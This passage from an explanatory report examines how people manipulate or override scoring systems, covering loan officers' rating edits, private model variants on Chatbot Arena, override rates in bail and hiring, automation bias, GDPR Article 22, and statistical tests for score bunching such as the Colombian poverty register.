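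Across all the loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials (1.63 trials) was associated with a 10–15% rise in the default rate according to the 2013 paper's introduction, or 12–16% according to its results section. These are relative increases, equal to about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on an average default rate of 2.49%. The customer's first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, as one would expect if the edits contained little true information.

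Defaults were also more common when officers spent less time on each trial, and when their edits reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers had to document any income they added, but they could reduce the debt total by leaving a debt out. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but a missing debt is much harder to spot in paperwork than an invented salary.

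These tests cannot determine whether an officer manipulated a particular loan. Correcting a typing error also takes only seconds, and nearly 88% of the loans accepted at a rating of 14 after more than two trials did not default in their first year. The evidence is strong because the patterns are consistent across many thousands of loans.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later journal version, reaches the same main conclusion from "almost a quarter million" applications. It reports that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It also estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

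An operator who makes only valid corrections can still influence a selection. Suppose a fault in converting PDFs removed the last page from 40 of the funder's 1,000 applications, and the operator discovers it while looking into why a friend came 53rd. Repairing and rescoring only the friend's file would correct a real error but leave the other 39 applicants at a disadvantage. The operator should check every file for the fault, then repair and rescore all those affected. A funder has no equivalent of a loan default rate for checking later whether a correction was honest, so it has even more reason to treat all affected applicants alike.

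### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can do something similar with whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes and an 11-point lead about 52%. Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

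Arena also lets developers test unreleased models anonymously. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, and Google had ten on the main site. According to the paper's conference version, the one model that came out of Meta's 27 tests entered the public leaderboard in second place.

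That model was not the one Meta released to the public, as Willison (2025) recounted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Willison also reproduced Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Switching models in this way is a separate problem from testing many variants.

A model's score reflects both its strength and some luck, because only a limited number of people vote on it. The highest score among several variants is likely to have benefited from good luck, so on average it overstates that variant's strength, even if all the variants are equally good.

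Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

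Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. A better criticism is that one pair of scores can't show how large the benefit usually is.

If the margins of error are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. As a rough estimate, if the errors are independent, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

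Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in the paper's summary, but about 50 from testing 20 in the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the bell curves used to generate scores in the original simulation, and that this spread determined the result. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in. More votes make each score less noisy, which could explain why this gain is lower than the rough estimate of 20. On this evidence, luck alone probably adds much less than 100 points, though even 11 can change a model's place in a crowded part of the ranking.

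Tests on other data support Arena's claim that new votes remove the effect of luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it did better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the process had not used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the improvement on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

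New votes do not remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing among variants that really differ. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best models. That view is reasonable if voters' preferences match what users want, but Willison notes that voters tend to favour features such as bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, which may have little to do with quality. Choosing among variants also distorts comparisons between companies. In one of the simulations by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by publishing the best of several variants, while the rival entered only one.

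The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena says it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Even if the policy was open to every developer, it could still have mostly benefited those who knew about it and could afford to build dozens of variants.

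Arena, then called LMArena, changed some of its rules after the criticism. Its May 2025 policy explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The company also promised to publish every vote used for the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce the scores. But it would still send the results of private tests only to the developer, and it would label any data it released on models that had never been on the leaderboard "anonymous".

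By April 2026, Arena had added conditions for scoring a model shortly before its public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if they differ. These conditions address what happened with Llama 4, but a developer could still meet both after testing 27 variants and keeping the best.

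### Counting the discarded runs

*Discarded runs* are runs whose results someone saw but neither used nor reported. A log of accepted results omits them, so it can be accurate and still reveal very little. Suppose the funder's log contains one run, in which the operator's friend came 48th and won a grant. If the friend wins in 30% of runs, an operator who honestly ran the system once would get a win 30% of the time, while one willing to run it up to five times would get a win 83% of the time. The log entry looks the same in both cases, so a reader who does not know how many runs there were can't tell which is more likely.

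Detecting whether an operator reran the system and kept the preferred result requires a count of all runs, including partial runs, trial runs and those that ended in an error. Proof that the published run took place is not enough, because an operator could obtain equally good proof for each of five runs and show only one. A count of only complete runs would miss an operator who pastes a single application into the model ten times to learn how its score varies.

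Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Willison asks only for a note beside each top model showing how many variants the developer tried and how they scored. Both proposals would let readers judge how much of a high score might come from selection, but only the limit would reduce the advantage of testing many variants.

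A funder could do the same by publishing the number of runs, the result of each, and the reason for discarding any of them. As when removing a configuration, a good reason is one that would apply no matter who was winning, such as missing scores. If the operator discarded one run as "unsatisfactory" and the friend won only in the next, the applicants have good grounds to ask what was wrong with the first.

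The count of runs should not come from the operator alone. The model's supplier may have its own usage records, which an auditor could compare with the funder's log. Those records would still miss runs the operator made through a personal account or on a copy of the model on another computer. If anyone can use the model, the funder can show how many runs took place on its own system, but it can hardly prove that nobody ran the same applications elsewhere.

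## Overruling the system by hand

Many organisations allow overrides, such as moving a proposal from 53rd place into the top 50 or turning down a job candidate the software recommended. Overrides are easier to count than discarded runs because the system's output and the final decision may both be on file. But a count can mislead, as it would have at the European bank whose loan officers edited customers' debts. The bank did not allow rejections to be overridden, so a count of overridden rejections would have been zero the whole time.

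### Four measures of overrides

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions, and the choice of denominator can change how large it looks. Suppose a panel replaces ten of the funder's 50 winners with ten other applicants. It has changed the result for only 2% of applicants (20 of 1,000), but it has decided 20% of the grants (ten of 50).

The override rate also doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right, and two reviewers each override ten of them, a rate of 10%. The first reverses eight mistakes and two correct decisions, which leaves 96 right. The second reverses one mistake and nine correct decisions, which leaves 82 right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore recommends measuring both how often people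 catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

The direction of overrides matters too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who received an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges detained about ten against the algorithm's advice and released about nine against it. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, but these rates make them look lenient only because the algorithm recommended release far more often, in about 84% of cases.

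In a contest with a fixed number of places, every promotion forces a demotion, so the two totals always match. It is more useful to compare the people who moved up with the people who moved down. If seven of the ten applications the panel promoted came from panel members' own universities, the applicants deserve an explanation.

Breaking the rate down by score shows how strongly people disagree with the system. In this invented example, two panels each make 20 changes to the funder's list, removing ten winners and promoting ten other applications.

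| Model's ranking | Applications | Changes by panel A | Changes by panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 26–50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 0 | 8 |

Panel A only settles close calls, some of which might have gone the other way if the model had been run again. Panel B uses a different standard from the model's for what makes a good proposal. Its members may have information that the model lacks, or they may be doing favours, and the table doesn't show which.

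A breakdown by score can also show how much the recommendation sways people. In the bail data, the advice switched from release to detain when the risk score for a new arrest rose from 5 to 6, and the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that threshold. So the judges responded to the advice, even though they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

The fourth measure is how much override rates vary between people who receive comparable cases. If one officer overrides 5% of cases and a colleague overrides 25%, the difference may come from their habits or from their cases. Random assignment separates the two explanations because it gives each officer the same mix of cases, apart from chance.

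Suppose two officers each receive 200 cases at random, and one overrides 10% of them while the other overrides 20%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of ten points is unlikely to be luck. With 20 cases each, the standard error is about 11 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. An organisation with 50 officers should also expect a few wide gaps by chance.

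Assignment can be nearly random without a lottery. In the bail court, about 60 judges worked on a rota that ran day and night. People arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, but within a given kind of shift, the choice of judge was close to random. After adjusting for shift and time, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%.

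A person's override rate can also change with the circumstances. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) presents models in which a judge follows a tool more when it appears in more cases, and less after seeing it flag many people as high risk or make mistakes. The paper uses simulations to illustrate these effects, so their size in practice is uncertain. But a funder that tests an AI on half of its applications should be wary of assuming that its staff would override it at the same rate if it were used on all of them.

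### Judges and a bail algorithm

Measuring whether overrides improve decisions requires a definition of a good decision. Bail is unusually suitable because the aim can be clear. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law gives judges deciding bail the single aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ends.

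The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and risk scores based on age, criminal history and the current charges. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

A judge who releases more people may have more misconduct among them simply from being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

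ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share)

If ΔM is positive, the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate. The difficulty is that the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes in four steps:

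1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score. Because assignment was close to random, each judge's share of this group should be about equally risky on average.
2. For each judge, plot the percentage released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group.
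4. Repeat this for other risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

For all defendants together, the line reached 14.7%. The findings depend heavily on the random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released people at random, although the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points.

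The averages show how judges can do worse than a coin flip. Out of every 100 defendants, about 83 went free, and 15.9% of them, or about 13 people, committed misconduct. If all 100 had gone free, an estimated 14.7 would have done so. Detaining 17 people therefore prevented only one or two cases. On this rough calculation, roughly 9% of those 17 would have committed misconduct, so the people in jail were safer on average than the people the judges released.

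The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. Their success was probably not luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after correcting for noise.

The two groups seem to have used the extra information differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

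When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the weaker results probably don't come from judges pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. They also found that the more accurate judges tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants, so a concern for racial fairness does not explain the weaker results.

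### Managers and a hiring test

Employers rarely assign applicants to managers at random, and they may disagree on what makes a good hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

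A simple count of yellow and red hires would be unfair to a manager who had few green applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues instead counted every pair in which a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating, then divided by the largest number of such pairs possible:

exception rate = [yellow hired × green passed over + red hired × (green + yellow passed over)] ÷ maximum possible

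Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager passed over four greens to hire the yellow, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum would have been 18, if the manager had hired three yellows and passed over all six greens. The exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, the same as the average Hoffman and colleagues found.

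Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. That difference is small in a job where the median worker stayed 99 days. But the test had lengthened stays by about a quarter, and this gain was less than half as large at locations with exception rates one standard deviation above average.

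Where Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it, which is some evidence against the possibility that managers accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer, and those rated yellow about 12% longer, than the red-rated people hired ahead of them.

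This evidence is weaker than the bail evidence because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The researchers also could not see job offers, so if every green applicant had turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. However, a manager whose green applicants were unusually weak could still look worse than he or she was.

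### Call workers and a faulty risk score

The systems in the bail and hiring studies worked as their designers intended. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what people do when a system has a fault. They looked at workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. It marked the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, though workers could decline one with a supervisor's approval.

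Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed workers scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Workers investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake.

Workers did even better with scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of those underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

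Workers could overrule a faulty score without noticing the fault, because anyone who gave the score only some weight and read the records would have produced the same pattern. The workers still had the call itself and could separately view the data that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who start the job with the tool in place would do as well.

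These encouraging results have limits. Most of the errors were small, and workers still investigated over half of the families that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. A "correct" score also means only the score the model should have shown, which may differ from the real danger to a child.

The bail and child-welfare results are compatible. The judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they were trying to predict better than a formula that worked. The call workers had better sources, and some of the scores they saw were wrong for reasons they could find in the records. People may well be better at noticing a wrong input than at improving a sound prediction. A grant reviewer who sees that the model received only half of a proposal has a better reason to overrule it than one who just feels that 53rd place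 is too low.

### Approving nearly everything

A person with full power to override may hardly ever use it. Someone who has to approve 1,000 results in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. In that case, whoever picked the model and wrote the prompt makes the choices that matter, even if the approver's name is on every decision.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy deserves. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice when it deserves more trust. A low override rate does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer may have read every case and agreed. One way to tell the difference is to have people make a judgement before they see the system's output, then count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method in a study of pathology.

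Recent experiments show how far biased advice can move people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates for interview. The five were two qualified White candidates, two qualified candidates from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) and one unqualified candidate. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group by two to one. The table gives the estimated probability that they favoured the White candidates.

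| Simulated AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Recommends one from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours the other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

The level of bias in the moderate condition came from tests of real language models. In that condition, the AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and the participants did so 75% of the time. Participants resisted the AI only when its bias was total, and then only slightly.

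Wilson and colleagues made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so participants never had to choose a plainly worse person to follow the advice. They might have resisted more if they had. The bias is hard to notice in a single shortlist, which is one reason case-by-case review is a poor safeguard against it. The participants were online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience, but experience made no significant difference to their choices.

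Professionals did not do much better in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals often rejected the advice, but no more often when the AI was biased. They followed it in 55% of cases either way. EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

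People also err by overriding a system that is right. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the US warship Vincennes did this in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner and shot the plane down. The study compared 236 cadets at the US military academy, West Point, with 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Their training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not prove it.

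Small features of the work can affect how often people intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer whose software accepts a recommendation with one click, but requires a written reason for rejecting it, can expect fewer overrides without forbidding any. Written reasons also provide a record of why people rejected recommendations, so it may be better to ask for a short reason for both accepting and rejecting them.

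### When the law treats a decision as automated

Whether an approver makes any difference also matters legally. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions, such as explicit consent. The restriction does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to involve one.

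European guidelines say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, tried to make this more concrete in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft suggests asking whether assessors have information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can correct or disregard its data, and on what basis they may overrule it. It also covers workload, authority and training. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor can help only because they can also see that the worker had a dentist appointment.

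The AP notes that the meaning of "meaningful" is not fully settled, and it does not present its questions as a checklist. Judged by those questions, the Allegheny call workers would do well because they could draw on both the call and the underlying records, while someone given only a score and 30 seconds would do badly, regardless of how many forms they signed.

SCHUFA, a German agency, supplies credit scores to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature on the refusal is therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, cites the SCHUFA ruling as one of two that established a link between fairness and human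 intervention.

Override records could help show how strongly a lender relies on a score. If the lender refuses almost everyone below a certain score, including people with otherwise strong applications, the score is probably deciding those cases. A high overall rate of agreement between scores and employees' decisions would be weaker evidence, since the decisions of a careful employee judging independently should match a good score for most applicants.

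New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool and tell candidates about the tool, but only if they use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. An employer can therefore avoid these requirements by claiming that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

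Such an employer may be sincere but wrong. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants said that the AI's recommendations were not important to them. Their choices still shifted by about 49 percentage points on average when the AI recommended only candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job, and by about four points when it recommended only candidates who fitted them. Recruiters' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how much a score influenced them. Cases in which the score and the other criteria favoured different candidates would be better evidence.

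Whether Article 22 or Local Law 144 applies depends on how much a person contributes to the decision, but as of late 2026 neither sets a numerical minimum for that contribution, such as an override rate or reading time. A minimum override rate would be a bad idea anyway, because reviewers could meet it by reversing good decisions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* uses the résumé experiment to argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately spot and correct an AI's bias.

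### Whether less discretion is better

One argument for restricting overrides is that they make decisions worse on average. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and recruits hired by managers who often overruled the hiring test left sooner. Restricting overrides also reduces the opportunity for favouritism. A funder that forbids its panel to change the ranking avoids a situation in which seven of ten promoted applications come from panel members' universities.

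But the averages come from systems whose predictions had been checked against what people later did. The bail algorithm's developers had tested it on defendants in the same city, and the hiring test's provider had matched applicants' answers with their later performance. A language model scoring grant proposals has no comparable record, and even the best one that Thelwall and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with individual reviewers. The judges' failure to improve on the bail algorithm is therefore weak grounds for trusting such a model.

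Supporters of discretion can also point to overrides that seem to have worked. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia whose risk scores lay near the boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. The researchers concluded that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and the lenient ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending by anyone who receives it, so the result does not show that the officers picked the right people.

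A ban may also move discretion somewhere harder to see, as it did when the bank's loan officers started editing the inputs. In Europe, if an organisation removes its reviewers' power to change a decision, the decision may count as solely automated under Article 22 and become subject to legal restrictions that did not apply before.

A compromise would be to let only the best people override the system. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and constraining the least skilled, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest limits aimed particularly at managers who make many exceptions. Both require a reliable way to tell who overrides well. Even with almost 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show this. A funder that makes 50 grants a year and has no agreed measure of which ones succeeded could not realistically identify its best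 decision-makers.

The funder can still treat different reasons for overriding differently. Anyone who finds a missing page or a misread budget should be able to stop the process, and the funder should then correct the same fault in every file. For changes that rest on a reviewer's judgement of quality, the funder could limit overrides to applications near the cut-off and have reviewers score those before they see the model's ranking. If the panel reads only the top 100 of 1,000 applications, it does a tenth of the original reading. But a strong proposal that the model ranked 400th would go unread, so the funder should also give the panel a random sample from the other 900.

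## Finding traces of discretion in the results

Rejected applicants rarely learn how many times an operator ran the system or whom a panel moved up. At best they may get everyone's scores and the list of winners, which let them check whether unusually many scores fall just on the winning side of the cut-off. If they also have the stored applications, they can recompute the scores. If they know who is connected to the operator, they can compare those people's success rate with the rate expected by chance.

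### Bunching at a cut-off

Suppose a funder promises a grant to every application that scores 80 or more. Applicants can raise their scores by writing better proposals, but they can't aim precisely enough to get 80 instead of 79. The number of applications should therefore change gradually from one score to the next, with about as many at 80 as at 79. An operator who lifts applications from 79 to 80 leaves unusually few at 79 and unusually many at 80.

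McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned this idea into a widely used statistical test. McCrary imagines a doctor who plans to give a drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If the patients find out, room A gets crowded. The test looks for similar crowding in two steps:

1. Draw a fine histogram of the scores, with no bar that includes scores from both sides of the cut-off.
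2. Fit a smooth line to the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bars nearest the cut-off, and find the height of each line where it meets the cut-off.

If f₊ is the height just above the cut-off and f₋ the height just below, the size of the break is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

A θ of zero means no break, and 0.69 means that scores are twice as dense just above the cut-off as just below. The approximate standard error is

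√[(24/5) × (1/nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

where n is the number of applications and h is how far from the cut-off the test looks. A θ more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be luck.

If there are 1,000 applications, with about 20 at each score near 80, and the test uses scores within five points of 80, the standard error of θ is about 0.31. The density of scores just above 80 would then have to be nearly twice the density just below it for the test to find a significant difference. An operator who raised three friends' scores from 78 to 81 would change θ by only about 0.1.

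McCrary applied the test to U.S. House elections from 1900 to 1990 and to the House's own votes on bills. The elections had no significant break at the point where a candidate wins. The votes on bills had a large break at the point where a bill passes, because representatives can bargain beforehand and the bills that reach the floor tend to be those expected to pass narrowly. A break is good evidence that someone could control which side of the line a result fell on, but that control may be legitimate.

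The test can also miss manipulation in both directions. If teachers fail some pupils who had just passed an exam and pass an equal number who had just failed, the two groups cancel out in the histogram. This is a serious weakness for a contest with 50 places, because an operator who swaps the scores of the 50th and 53rd applications changes who wins without changing the histogram.

### The Colombian poverty score

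Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a national register of the poor and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and scoring software, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records, covering roughly 40% of the country's population.

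In the early years the scores had no clear break at 47. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared exactly at 47, with too many families just below the line and too few just above. The break grew in the following years.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the sudden drop in the number of scores above 47. The formula did not create the drop, since the scores from its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers show no break there. Scores were also smooth at 47 when the researchers applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, before and after Colombia's 1999 recession. The mix of neighbourhoods that officials visited stayed fairly steady, which suggests they had not become better at finding poor ones. A recession or better targeting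 would also have moved the whole distribution towards lower scores, rather than causing a sudden drop at one number.

The researchers then looked for municipalities and months in which an unusually large share of families matched another family on all four parts of the score. This turned up about 415,000 people. About 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all scored 31 and had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Families lying to interviewers could hardly have produced that pattern, which suggests that someone in the office did.

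An investigator who ran only the density test would probably have missed those 45,000 people, because their score of 31 was too far from the cut-off of 47 to add to the cluster of scores next to it.

Local politicians had a motive, since voters wanted the benefits. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In the six months before mayoral elections, the break was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been closer. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a break about 0.18 standard deviations larger. The researchers found no such link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. The break was also slightly smaller where newspapers and community organisations were more common. These associations are modest, but together with the timing they make a political explanation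 more plausible than a clerical one.

By a rough estimate, officials in Colombia changed the scores of about three million people, which cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. When the country began a second register in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to adjust a score to meet the cut-off, but it also prevents outsiders from recomputing anyone's score.

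### Bunching that no official caused

Scores from a language model may cluster at a cut-off even if no one has adjusted them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. If the pass mark were 7.5, every passing essay would have exactly that score. A Llama model gave nearly everything an 8 in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of models that rate how AI could be used in different occupations.

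The scoring scale also affects the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers against the same criteria on 13 numerical scales. Switching from a 0-to-5 scale to another moved 14.2% of the scores by more than ten points out of 100. An investigator who finds a cluster of scores at 80 should therefore check whether the same configuration also produces one on applications that nobody had a reason to favour, such as last year's.

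Scores that take only a few values also pose a technical problem, because McCrary's test assumes continuous scores. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) proposes comparing the number of cases exactly at the threshold with the number a smooth pattern would predict. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, object that the usual tests leave the tester too many choices, such as which type of curve to fit. Their alternative takes its intervals from Benford's Law, a regularity in the first digits of many real-world numbers. It removes several of those choices, but the tester still has to set an acceptance level and a maximum number of steps.

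Some funders set a minimum for each of several scores, such as quality and feasibility, so the cut-off is a boundary instead of a single number. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the idea to such cases. The applications closest to the boundary should split about evenly between winners and losers along its whole length, so a stretch where nearly all of them win is worth checking.

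Even a real break in the scores doesn't show who caused it. Georgia, in the Caucasus, pays welfare according to a household score, and benefits drop sharply at 65,000. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) found that the distribution of households' first scores was smooth at that point, while final scores bunched just below it. The records showed who had asked for each reassessment. Requests from households jumped by 20 percentage points at 65,000, from a base of about 10%, while reassessments started by the agency did not jump at all. Households that asked for a second interview often no longer reported livestock and other rural assets, which are easy to sell or hide. The histogram alone would have been equally consistent with corrupt officials altering the scores. The researchers could tell the two explanations apart because the agency had kept both the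 first scores and the reasons for reassessment. Similarly, the European bank's archive of loan-scoring trials showed a jump at the cut-off that was absent from its official records.

### Recomputing the score

An operator might also leave the inputs unchanged and type a better score into the table. Anyone who has the formula and the stored inputs can catch this by recalculating the score.

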